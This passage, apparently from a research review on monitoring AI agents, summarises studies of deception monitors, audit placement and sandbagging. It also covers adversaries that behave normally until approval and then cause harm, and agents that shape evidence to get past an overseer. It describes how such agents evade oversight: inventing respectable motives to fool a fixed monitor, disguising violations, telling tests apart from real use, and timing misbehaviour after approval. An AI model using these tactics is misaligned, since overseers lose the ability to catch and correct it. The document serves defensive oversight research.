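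With changing rewards, the share of programming problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% or 60.8% with fixed rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver was trained alone. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong code for 56.8%, against 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it also declined more often, solved fewer problems overall than that version, and scored worse than the untrained model on the value measure that the controller had been maximising. Each method had only one training run. Wrong code isn't necessarily deceptive, so the experiment shows that changing rewards can make a model more cautious, but not whether it makes one more honest.

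*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured deception more directly. A monitor reads everything the agent did and either accuses it of deception or clears it. A separate verifier model checks the monitor's claim against the record. The monitor gains c for exposing real deception, gets nothing for correctly clearing the agent and loses c for a wrong verdict. Li and colleagues prove that the agent is honest in every equilibrium if the verifier's average score is always within c/2 of the correct one and the agent's penalty outweighs what it can gain by deceiving. The c/2 limit ensures that a correct verdict always earns the monitor more than a wrong one.

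In one test, the agent played a professional who was hiding a motive or a mistake, and a user asked about it. The table shows the share of deceptive answers.

| Agent | Original model | Trained for task reward only | With a fixed monitor | With a critic that isn't trained | With a monitor that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
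| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 30.9% | 80.1% | 96.6% | 7.2% |

With the fixed monitor, deception fell early in training and then rose sharply, as the agents learned to invent respectable motives or to describe deliberate harm as an honest mistake. When the monitor kept learning, it penalised these tricks too. A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, held the Qwen3-8B agent's deception rate to 5.6%. In another test, agents could look up answers with a forbidden tool. Training on task reward alone raised the tool's use to almost 100%, and the learning monitor reduced it to zero.

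These results are encouraging, but the learning monitor's deception rates have reported spreads of 13 to 19 percentage points, which are larger than the rates themselves. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human annotators 93.3% of the time. If the agents had learned to lie in a way that neither the monitor nor this judge caught, the tests would have counted those lies as honest answers. The monitor also read every transcript in full, so the tests don't show how well the method works when the budget allows only limited checking.

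### Where to place audits when agents learn slowly

Agents can also watch each other. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many OpenAI agents could read the message board where others were planning it, yet METR found no attempt to alert humans in the transcripts it reviewed. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) ask what audits would teach such agents to alert humans.

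In one game, several agents witness each task, and any of them can stop it by reporting. The team earns a reward for every completed task, safe or not. The auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about an unsafe task. If the expected fines exceed the reward, the team does best when everyone reports.

A team that has already learned to stay silent may never learn to report, even when reporting would earn more. Suppose the tasks are worth 1, the expected fines for complete silence add up to 1.5, and four agents witness each task. Universal silence earns −0.5 and universal reporting earns 0. But if all the agents share one policy and lower their probability of silence from 100% to 99%, the chance that all four witnesses of a task stay silent falls to 96.1%. The team loses 0.039 in rewards and saves only 0.015 in fines, so a learner that moves in small steps goes back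 to silence. Expected fines would have to exceed 4 before the first small step away from silence increased the team's earnings.

Casheekar and Tangirala then compared ways of allocating the same audit budget. They used teams of 64 agents, divided into groups. The agents in each group shared a small neural network, and witnesses of the same task were in different groups. All the teams started silent.

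| Allocation | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs that learned to report only unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same audit probability for every agent | 99.98% | 0 of 192 |
| Chosen to deter every possible silent coalition | 99.62% | 0 of 192 |
| Chosen to teach one group at a time | 57.41% | 22 of 192 |

The most successful allocation audits one group enough that it learns to report regardless of what the other groups do. Its reports stop some tasks, so the other groups have less to gain from silence and need fewer audits. In earlier runs, this allocation left 40 to 51 of the 64 agents without any audits. A strategic system would move its unsafe work to those agents, but the agents in this experiment couldn't reassign work. An overseer should therefore be wary of concentrating audits this way when agents can choose who does the work.

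A larger budget also helped, with equal audits succeeding in 41 of 48 runs at eight times the budget. But the experiment used tiny networks, a one-step game and error-free audits, so its numbers are a poor guide to how many audits a team of language models would need.

### Do penalties and detection risk move an AI system?

The game theory assumes that an agent weighs its gain against its chance of being caught. During training, a penalty can have an effect without this calculation. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. Once a model is in use with fixed weights, catching one agent teaches the model nothing unless it finds out, though a later model could be trained on the result. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty of 9 or 99. A model with goals of its own might want to avoid retraining or losing its permissions,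 but an overseer can't assume that every model does.

Even in training, agents don't reliably find the behaviour with the highest reward. In Casheekar and Tangirala's first set of runs, a network shared by the whole team failed to learn selective reporting in all 48 attempts, although reporting unsafe tasks was the best policy. When the agents all acted on the same random draw, it learned to do so in all 48, with the same audit budget. Whether the audits worked therefore depended on how the agents learned and acted.

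An agent that does respond to penalties may respond by hiding better. Return to the inspection game with a penalty of 9, and suppose that for an effort of 0.1 the agent can disguise a violation so that an inspection catches it only 20% of the time. At the announced inspection rate of 11%, a disguised violation is worth

1 − 0.1 − 0.11 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.68

so the agent violates after all. To deter it, the overseer would have to inspect more than 45% of the time. The fixed monitor in Li and colleagues' tests suggests that training can produce this response.

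Some models may respond to signs of monitoring rather than to how often it happens. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that models can behave differently under evaluation than in real use. No penalty deters a model that behaves well only when it can tell it is being watched. The overseer then has to make inspected runs indistinguishable from the others, or choose which runs to read only after they have finished.

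To test whether her agents respond to detection risk, an overseer could tell one group that she reviews 5% of their work and a similar group that she reviews 50%, then secretly review the same random share of both. If violations fell from 5% of transcripts in the first group to 2.5% in the second, she would need about 900 transcripts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, she would need about 47,000 from each. She might also see fewer violations because the agents had become better at hiding them, so she should use a monitor that played no part in their training and plant some known violations to check whether it catches them.

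If the agents turn out not to respond to monitoring, she should treat their violation rate as fixed and value inspections only for the violations they catch and the information they provide. In the inspection game, a fixed violation rate of 10% would make it worthwhile to inspect everything, for a loss of 1. The expected loss would be 2 with no inspections and 1.89 with inspections 11% of the time. At a fixed rate of 2%, an inspection would prevent an average loss of only 0.4, so it would be worthwhile only as exploration. The search and testing rules from the earlier sections apply again, because the agents aren't reacting to them.

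An overseer who doesn't know whether an agent anticipates monitoring can split her budget between targeted and random inspections. Inspections prompted by suspicion do well against agents that don't anticipate them, while random inspections that could fall on any agent limit what a strategic one can exploit. Better monitors and inspections that use less of the budget help in either case. So does removing the opportunity to misbehave, for example by denying an agent write access to the tests used to judge its work, because this doesn't rely on deterrence.

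## Can a clean record justify an end to monitoring?

An overseer with a small budget will want to test an agent thoroughly, approve it, and then use her remaining budget to monitor elsewhere. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm this can allow. If an adversary can see when approval is given, and approval is final, it can defeat every test by behaving normally until then.

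### Why waiting works against any test

Suppose a normal agent causes a harmful event in a fraction p of its episodes, and an agent influenced by the adversary causes one in a larger fraction v. The overseer can use any test, including one that adapts to earlier results or secretly draws tasks at random. If the agent passes, it runs for H more episodes without monitoring. The test must approve normal agents with probability at least 1 − γ, or it would be of little use.

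Now imagine two agents taking the test with the same tasks and the same random draws. One is normal. The adversary has access to the other but does nothing until approval. The overseer sees the same behaviour from both, so she approves both at the same moment or neither. After approval, the second agent causes harmful events at rate v instead of p. The adversary therefore adds, on average, at least

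H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

harmful events. With 40 later episodes, event rates of 0.9 and 0.225, and 95% approval of normal agents, that is 40 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 26.

The adversary has to see the approval before its next action and keep its access afterwards. During the test, it must reproduce everything the overseer observes, not just the usual rate of harmful events. It doesn't need to know how the test works.

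A sample of 299 clean transcripts still rules out a failure rate of 1%, but only for the system's behaviour before approval, when the sample was drawn.

### Why a stricter test does not help

The only property of the test that affects the formula is its chance of approving a normal agent. A stricter test gathers more evidence about the period when the adversary is doing nothing, and it can require far more trials than the budget allows. Singh calculates that ruling out an event rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 45% takes about 22,942 trials on average, compared with a test budget of 40. A waiting adversary would pass that test as often as a normal agent does.

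Approving an agent later reduces harmful events only within a fixed period. If the overseer approves it after 10 of 40 episodes, the adversary can add about 20 harmful events in the other 30. If she approves it after all 40, the adversary adds none in that period but can still add them in the episodes she allows afterwards. Shorter approvals don't solve the problem either, because four unwatched periods of ten episodes give the adversary about as many opportunities as one of 40.

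The overseer can reduce the harm by approving fewer agents, but even if she approves only half of the normal agents, the adversary still adds 13.5 events. Limiting what agents can do may work better. If tighter permissions cut v from 0.9 to 0.4, the figure falls from 26 to about 7 at the same approval rate.

### What happened in simulations

Singh tested adversaries that waited for approval. In a simulation of cooperating robots, one adversary caused harmful events in 34 of the 36 episodes after approval. A harmful event meant that the robots' planned movements brought them too close together, even if they would not have touched.

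Another experiment used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents work with simulated tools. All 48 assessments ended in approval. Singh then continued each one from the same point for four tasks, once with the adversary active and once without it. There were 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the adversary active and none in 191 tasks without it, where one further task timed out.

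Hiding the approval gave only partial protection. In a third experiment, a language model acting as the adversary received a hint before each task about whether the assessment was over, and the hints were right 80% of the time. The model's average estimate of the probability that approval had already happened was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. With random hints, the averages were 0.14 and 0.49. The informative hints raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks, although the difference could be due to chance if the missing task outcomes had all counted against it.

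### Approval that the overseer can withdraw

The proof fails if the overseer keeps monitoring the agent after approving it and can stop it. She then needs a rule for when to stop it, and Singh proposes a mixture likelihood-ratio monitor for this.

The monitor works like the bets described earlier. The overseer sets a reference rate p₀, the highest event rate she accepts as normal, and bets that the true rate is higher. Since she doesn't know how much higher, she divides her starting dollar equally among H bets, on rates r spaced evenly between p₀ and 1. After t episodes with K harmful events, her total wealth is the average over all the bets of

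(r/p₀)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K)

She permanently withdraws approval when this average reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, a normal agent whose event rate never exceeds p₀ loses its approval with probability at most α.

To avoid an alarm, the adversary has to keep every bet from winning too much. Each bet starts with 1/H of a dollar, so none can have multiplied its stake by more than H/α. But if the number of harmful events exceeds p₀ × t by some amount x, the bet closest to the observed rate has multiplied its stake by roughly e^(2x²/t) or more. The excess x therefore can't grow much faster than the square root of t. For H of at least 8, the exact bound is

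excess ≤ √(H/2 × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1

The p₀ term accounts for gaps between the bets, and the 1 for the event that triggers the alarm. The bound holds even if the adversary knows the rule and can see the overseer's wealth at every step.

With a reference rate p₀ of 0.225 and α at 5%, the bound for 40 episodes is about 13 extra events, half of what the adversary could add without a monitor. For 400 episodes, the bound is about 45, compared with 257 without a monitor. But if the overseer sets p₀ above the normal rate, the adversary can also exploit the difference in every episode.

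A monitor with only one bet has no such bound. Suppose the reference rate p₀ is 5% and the overseer bets everything on a rate of 50%. That bet tends to lose whenever the true rate is below about 22%. An adversary that causes harm in 10% of episodes, twice the reference rate, has less than a one in five chance of ever triggering an alarm. In Singh's calculations for 100 robot episodes, the best adversary adds 35.2 events when the monitor uses a single bet on 88%, and 13.7 when it uses the mixture.

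### What the monitor prevented and what it cost

Singh then ran both monitors on 48 sets of 24 banking tasks. The adversary, again a language model, was given each monitor's rule and current value. The table gives averages per run.

| Monitoring | Runs stopped | Tasks done | Violations | Violations per task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| Single bet on a rate of 50% | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 | 0.28 |
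| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 | 0.31 |

The mixture prevented 8.19 violations per run, mostly by stopping the agent's work. At the unmonitored rate, the 11.79 tasks left undone would have included about 5.9 violations. The other 2.3 were prevented because the adversary acted less often while the agent was still running. Compared with the single bet, the mixture left about five more tasks undone for each additional violation it prevented. That trade makes sense for violations as serious as emptying a bank account, but not for ones that are easy to reverse.

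Neither monitor raised a false alarm in the 48 runs without an adversary. This was an easy test, because the monitors can raise an alarm only when there is a violation, and those runs contained none. The result is little evidence of how the monitors would handle agents that sometimes fail for innocent reasons.

The monitor can also react only after some harm has happened. At a reference rate of 5%, a violation on the first task multiplies the overseer's money by only 10.5. She needs it to grow 20-fold, so the adversary always gets at least two violations. On recorded runs of four tasks, the mixture would have cut violations only from 2.00 to 1.56. Singh concludes that over short periods the overseer can't rely on statistical monitoring alone and also needs limits on access and checks on actions as they happen.

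In these experiments, an independent program checked the outcome of every task. An overseer with a limited budget might check only a random fifth, chosen after the tasks have finished. For 200 tasks with the same settings as before, checking all of them would limit the excess to about 31 events. Checking 40 would limit the excess among those 40 to about 13, or roughly 66 across all 200. With no checks, the adversary could add 135. A clean record can therefore justify fewer checks if the overseer accepts the higher limit, but ending all checks would remove the limit.

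Singh did not release the code or the records of individual runs with the paper, so other researchers can't yet rebuild these experimental results.

### Would a deceptive model meet the conditions?

The adversary in Singh's work may be an outside attacker who interferes with an honest agent. All the adversaries in the experiments were external programs or models with a set objective, so the experiments give no evidence that a model would wait for approval of its own accord. But the proof doesn't depend on who is waiting, so it applies to any deceptive model that meets the proof's conditions.

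A deceptive model is more likely than an attacker to still be able to act after approval, because it keeps control of its own actions while an attacker might lose access. But the model has a harder time looking normal during the test. An attacker can do nothing and let the honest agent behave as usual, whereas a deceptive model has to imitate an honest one in everything the overseer examines, which may include its written reasoning and internal activations. If it fails, a test could in principle expose it.

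Even if nobody tells a deceptive model that it has been approved, it could guess from the kind of work it receives. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Some clues are hard to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such a task has reason to suspect a test.

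A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more after researchers removed their awareness of being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. But Singh cites experiments in which a model's stated awareness had little effect on its behaviour.

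A model could also misbehave only under some condition that is rare in tests, without knowing anything about approval. It needn't be deceptive. A self-driving car that handles snow badly will look safe if hardly any of its tests involve snow. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that if the condition arises in a share ε of test cases and a share δ of real use, and adds an average harm of L when it does, then any estimate of real-world risk from m random test cases has a worst-case average error of at least

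(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

If the condition arises in one test in 10,000 but in half of real use, and L is 1, the condition could add anything from 0 to 0.5 to the risk. After 1,000 tests, the error is still at least 0.11. An overseer who designs her own tests can do much better if she knows what to reproduce, for example by replaying real tasks. She can't do this if the condition depends on something she can't forge, such as a secret key used only in deployment.

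Reading the model's internals could help if the overseer has a probe that recognises the condition. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, then by Srivastava's formula about 15,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the probe is right 60% of the time, the number of samples is 16 times as large.

When a deceptive model runs as many copies, the overseer can limit the total harm by making all the copies share one approval. Suppose 1,000 copies do 40 tasks each. With separate monitors, each copy could add about 13 harmful events, for a total of about 13,000. A single monitor for all 40,000 tasks would limit the added events to about 540, plus any from tasks already under way when the alarm came. The overseer would have to be able to stop every copy at once, and a false alarm would stop 1,000 honest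 agents.

### When the agent underperforms on purpose

A clean record on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that the agent lacks them or that it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to hide them. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models sandbagging as a bandit problem in which the agent has to survive the test to collect its later rewards.

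The agent takes 50 tests, and each response scores from 0 (safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). It wants high scores, but if its total reaches a limit, the overseer retires it and it loses everything it has earned. Otherwise it gets T′ further steps without supervision. The most dangerous of its five possible actions scores 78.4 on average, so the agent maximises

expected reward during the tests + chance of passing × T′ × 78.4

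When T′ is 100, passing is worth 7,840 points. If the limit is 100, the agent can earn fewer than 100 points during the tests, so it mostly chooses safer actions.

Dyer and colleagues then used a likelihood ratio to distinguish this agent from an incompetent one that always takes the safest action. With a limit of 500 points, the ratio separated the two almost perfectly, however long the unsupervised period. With a limit of 100, it worked reasonably well when T′ was 10 but was almost useless when T′ was 100. This is because a capable agent can pass under a lenient limit while still taking some dangerous actions, which the incompetent agent never does, but to pass under a strict limit it has to act almost exactly like the incompetent agent.

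Honest agents can also exceed the strict limit. The incompetent agent occasionally gives a dangerous response by accident, and under the paper's score probabilities it would stay below 100 points only about 45% of the time.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the test is and of how long they could act freely afterwards. If approval can be withdrawn, the overseer doesn't need to hide the length of the unsupervised period, because the agent can expect it to be shorter. However, the overseer can only use their ratio if it knows how a sandbagging agent would behave, and Dyer and colleagues warn that an agent that anticipated the ratio could sandbag differently.

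Tests on language models give similar reasons for caution. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators who saw only the models' outputs and reasoning failed to detect those trained to underperform. Further training was the most effective way to expose these models, but it sometimes improved honest models by a similar amount. The paper therefore suggests that bringing out a model's full ability may be more practical than proving it was hiding something.

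### When the agent shapes the evidence

Singh's monitor requires trustworthy reports of what happened. In *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, Budkuley and Choudhari (2026) study an observer whose evidence comes from a sender with a stake in her decision. The sender knows when a hidden change occurs and commits in advance to how its signals will depend on that change. The observer decides when to raise the alarm, and is penalised for a false alarm, for each step of delay, and for any probes she uses to get better signals.

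Her best response is still to act once the probability that the change has happened reaches a threshold, as in Shiryaev's rule. When probes use up resources, the threshold can vary with her beliefs about when the change happened.

In Budkuley and Choudhari's example, the observer gives a 0.2 probability to a change at step 1 and will raise the alarm at that step only if this probability reaches 0.3. The sender gains 1 if the change and the alarm both come at step 1. Without a signal, the observer waits and the sender gains nothing. The sender gains 0.2 on average by sending a signal that moves the observer's probability to 0.3 two-thirds of the time and to zero otherwise. Budkuley and Choudhari call this a benefit of deception, but the sender would also gain 0.2 on average by telling the observer the truth.

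A deceptive agent would want to prevent the alarm, and it could use the same method to do so. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent is deceptive, and she stops any agent at 30% or more. Without more evidence, she would stop it. But if an honest agent always looks clean and a deceptive one looks clean slightly less than 64% of the time, a clean result lowers her estimate to just under 30%. She then lets the agent continue about 86% of the time. Nearly two-thirds of deceptive agents get through, even though her reasoning is correct. If her initial estimate had been 10%, a deceptive agent could have looked clean every time and she would never have stopped it.

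This calculation assumes that she knows how often a deceptive agent looks clean. She probably wouldn't know this about a real agent, and she might trust clean results more than she should. Budkuley and Choudhari argue that an observer who can choose her own probes can limit what the sender gains. For an AI agent, a probe could be as simple as rerunning the tests on a machine the agent can't reach, instead of relying on its report that they passed.

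## How can an overseer's choices be scored against the best policy?

A company could let a language model or an experienced reviewer decide which agents to check next. To judge how well either chooses, the company has to know what the best policy would have caught on the same budget. It can work this out in a simulation, where the tester decides which agents are deceptive and can calculate the best policy exactly. Monitoring records aren't enough, because they leave out the deception nobody found.

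### Building the test

The simulated problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who makes a series of decisions without seeing the whole situation. The tester has to specify:

- the hidden state, which here is who is deceptive
- the overseer's possible actions, such as looking at A, accusing B or stopping
- the probability of each result of a look, given the hidden state
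- how the state can change between looks, for example if an honest agent may turn deceptive
- the budget, and the costs of looks, missed deception and false accusations

The overseer sees only the results of her looks. Her posterior contains everything she has learned from them about the hidden state, so the best policy depends only on the posterior and the remaining budget. The tester finds this policy by working backwards from the last look.

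In the three-agent example, a search that is still going has had only clean looks, so the number of clean looks at each agent determines the posterior. Let V be the most that the remaining looks can add to the probability of a catch, judged from the start. After the sixth look, V is zero. Before that,

V = largest, over the agents, of p × q × (1 − q)^m + V after one more clean look at that agent

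where m is the number of clean looks the agent has already had. Six looks give only 84 possible tallies, and the calculation returns 0.629, the figure for Blackwell's rule. Ten agents and 20 looks give about 30 million tallies, which a computer can still handle. The number grows much faster if looks return graded evidence or agents can change, so the tester should keep those problems small or use ones where theory supplies the best policy. For strategic agents who make claims that an auditor can check, Das and colleagues give an algorithm for the best adaptive policy on a fixed budget. Its running time grows with the square of the number of kinds of claim.

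The overseer under test receives the priors, the detection probabilities and the budget. It chooses an agent to check, learns the result and chooses again. The tester runs three simple policies on the same problems: checking the agents in turn, picking an agent at random, and always checking the most suspected agent. A language model isn't worth the cost of running if it does no better than checking the agents in turn.

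The tester should also shuffle the agents' names and order between problems, because language models can favour particular labels. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that models consistently preferred certain action letters, which partly explained their poor play.

### What to measure

The table compares four policies on the running example. A policy's shortfall is how far its detection probability falls below the best policy's. In the harm column, the deceptive agent does one unit of harm before each of the six looks until it is caught. In the last column, an opponent who knows the policy chooses the best agent to hide in and can't move afterwards.

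| Policy | Detection in six looks | Shortfall | Average looks if the search continues until a catch | Harm during six looks | Detection in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's rule | 0.629 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.07 | 0.49 |
| Taking turns | 0.597 | 0.032 | 8.8 | 4.19 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.538 | 0.091 | 10.1 | 4.37 | 0.34 |
| Most suspected first | 0.486 | 0.143 | 7.7 | 4.64 | 0 |

With a budget of six looks, always checking the most suspected agent does worse than choosing at random, but it does better if the search can continue past six. Reordering Blackwell's six looks to A, A, A, B, B, C would leave the shortfall at zero but raise the harm from 4.07 to 4.61.

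The tester can compute these figures without simulating any catches, by reporting "nothing found" after every look, recording all six of the overseer's choices, and calculating the detection probability from the known priors and values of q. Counting catches in simulated searches would take about 3,600 searches per policy for an 80% chance of distinguishing the policy of taking turns from the best policy.

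A shortfall of 0.03 may be large on one problem and small on another. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* reports a similar gap as a percentage, and by that measure taking turns loses 5% and checking the most suspected agent loses 23%. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which tests language models on games with hidden information, instead measures how much a model closes the gap between a simple "floor" agent and a Bayesian one. With random choice as the floor, taking turns closes 65% of the gap, and checking the most suspected agent scores −57%. These scores depend on which floor is used. On one of the paper's measures, a Qwen model closed 29% of the gap from the usual floor, but scored −43% when the floor was an agent that never updates its prior.

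If looks can raise false alarms, the tester also has to decide how much harm a false accusation does compared with the benefit of a catch. Suppose one overseer catches the culprit in 500 of 1,000 simulated searches and accuses an honest agent in 10, while another catches the culprit in 530 and accuses an honest agent in 100. The second overseer is better only if the benefit of one catch outweighs the harm of three false accusations.

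To check an overseer's beliefs, the tester asks it after each look how likely each agent is to be deceptive. Its statements are calibrated if agents to which it gives a 30% probability turn out to be deceptive 30% of the time. But an overseer who always gives each of the three agents one third is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in three is guilty, and it has learned nothing. After one clean look at each agent, the correct probabilities are 68%, 25% and 7%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct posterior b and the stated beliefs s:

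sum over the agents of b × ln(b / s)

This is zero when the two agree and about 0.30 for the overseer who gives each agent a probability of one third. It is especially large when the overseer almost rules out an agent that may well be guilty.

To score an overseer in the worst case, the tester must know how often it would check each agent. A language model has no written policy to inspect, so the tester runs it many times, finds the hiding place where it would catch deception least often, and estimates the catch rate there from fresh runs. With six looks, the best guaranteed catch rate is 0.584, from a policy that randomises among three sets of looks. Blackwell's order for the original priors falls short of that by 0.096 in the worst case.

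### Wrong beliefs or wrong choices

An overseer can choose badly because it misinterprets its observations or because it acts poorly on correct beliefs. To separate these errors, the tester reruns the problem and gives the overseer the correct posterior before every choice. Any improvement in its score measures the belief error, and the remaining shortfall from the best policy's score measures the choice error.

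| Overseer | Detection on its own beliefs | Detection with the correct posterior | Belief error | Choice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses p × q but never updates p | 0.200 | 0.629 | 0.429 | 0 |
| Checks the most suspected agent and updates correctly | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Checks the most suspected agent and never updates | 0.369 | 0.486 | 0.117 | 0.143 |

The overseer in the top row checks C six times because it never lowers its suspicion of C when a check finds nothing. It should use Bayes' rule to update its suspicion after each check. The overseer in the middle row needs a better rule for choosing what to check.

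Wrong beliefs don't always lead to worse choices. Suppose an overseer treats each clean look as half as strong evidence as it really is, multiplying an agent's weight by the square root of 1 − q instead of by 1 − q. After six clean looks, it puts A's probability at 60% instead of 69%. But it has checked C, B, B, A, A, A. The best policy makes the same six looks in a slightly different order, so the overseer's shortfall is zero. The tester should therefore report beliefs and choices separately.

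Another way to separate an overseer's beliefs from its choices is to give its stated beliefs to a program that chooses the best action for them. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked a language model to estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task where the true values were known, and had a program solve for the best decisions. The program's decisions were as good as decisions based on the true probabilities, and better than the model's own choices.

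Vatsa and Eiers also studied customer support for faulty phones, where an agent must choose which fault to check for next. Their program ranks checks by the probability of finding the fault per customer turn, much as Blackwell's rule ranks looks. Claude Opus 5.5 tended to ask about the most common fault only after asking about faults that never occurred. This had a limited effect on success, which depended on making every check, in almost any order. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's failures came from handing customers to a human while it still had checks to try.

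Sobotka and colleagues found a large choice error in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed hidden strategy, and the researchers used simple probes to extract an estimate of that strategy from each model's internal activations. Acting optimally on the estimate would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's average score was only 34% of the way from random to optimal play.

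Putting the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed what the models did, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. An overseer model could similarly fail to improve even if the tester gives it the correct posterior. But the standard prompt required the models to answer with only a single letter, so models that reason before answering may do better.

Choice error is also different from the loss caused by not knowing who is guilty. An overseer who knew the culprit could use all six looks on it and would catch it with probability 0.864. Taking turns falls 0.267 short of that, but 0.235 of the gap comes from uncertainty that even the best policy faces. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, make a similar split for gpt-oss-20b in a grid where the model has to fetch a key and reach a goal. They compare its action with the best one given its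 beliefs, which are estimated with probes and may be wrong. By this measure, reasoning reduced the choice error from 0.467 to 0.268, but the part due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so the total fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The rise may partly reflect the measurement, because the probes were less accurate at reading the model's position after reasoning.

### How well language models update and explore

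Filbry and colleagues compared models with two ideal reasoners. The first receives the same evidence as the model and shows what the model should believe. The second chooses its own experiments, so comparing the model with it also captures how beliefs affect later choices. A test of overseers could use both reasoners.

In one task, a model had to identify which of eight invented proteins it was measuring, given the exact probability of every result. The other task was a guessing game with yes-or-no questions about animals. The five models tested were Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and Phi-4 from 2024, and Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen-3.6-35B from 2026. Without written reasoning, all five ended up giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal reasoner did. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the correct posterior on the simpler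 protein problems, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner's performance throughout.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough when the probabilities had no simple formula. Gemini-2.5-Pro, from 2025, correctly identified that these problems required simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it approximated too roughly or reported results of simulations it had never run. With Python, it matched the ideal reasoner. An overseer model should therefore have a program to do the updating, or at least be able to write and run one.

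The overseer should also judge all the agents together in one conversation, not each in a separate one. When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, the answers broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, this happened in about one in 10 cases for Gemini-2.5-Pro and one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A model asked separately about agents A, B and C could give them probabilities that add up to more than one, which would distort any comparison of scores.

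Long monitoring periods may cause further errors. Sobotka and colleagues decoded models' belief updates during repeated games and found that they followed Bayes' rule fairly closely at first. By round 10, the updates' correlation with the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too weakly to new evidence.

Models seem to be worse at exploring than at updating. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model give 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model knew only their past results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5, released between 2023 and 2025, tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one. A standard bandit algorithm that gives extra credit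 to less-tested options usually came to favour the better helper.

Some mistakes are unavoidable in this test, because even after 25 questions each, the worse helper would be ahead about a fifth of the time. The models' avoidable mistake was to stop comparing the helpers after a few questions. In more complex tasks, telling models to balance exploration with using what they knew often worked less well than choosing helpers at random. An overseer model that has to learn which of two monitors is better could also stop comparing too early, so it would be safer to let an algorithm decide how often to try each one.

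Making a model's output more random doesn't reliably help either. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models explored too little whether the two options were equally good or one was clearly better, and that raising the sampling temperature mainly changed how their behaviour appeared. A stated plan to explore isn't good evidence of exploration. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but the strength of that stated intention didn't correlate with how new or rare their chosen experiments were. The tester should therefore score the looks a model makes and ignore its explanation of them.

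### Language models as overseers and inspected employees

In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) tested models as overseers of an AI assistant in a trivia game. The assistant played with three people in each of 25 teams. It helped them for 10 rounds to gain their trust, then misled them for 15. The overseer read chat logs and records of the players' choices and their trust in each other, then judged whether the assistant was malicious. Half the samples in the 10-round and 5-round tests were malicious, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

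| Model | Rounds in each sample | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 51.2% |
| o3 | 5 | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 79.4% |
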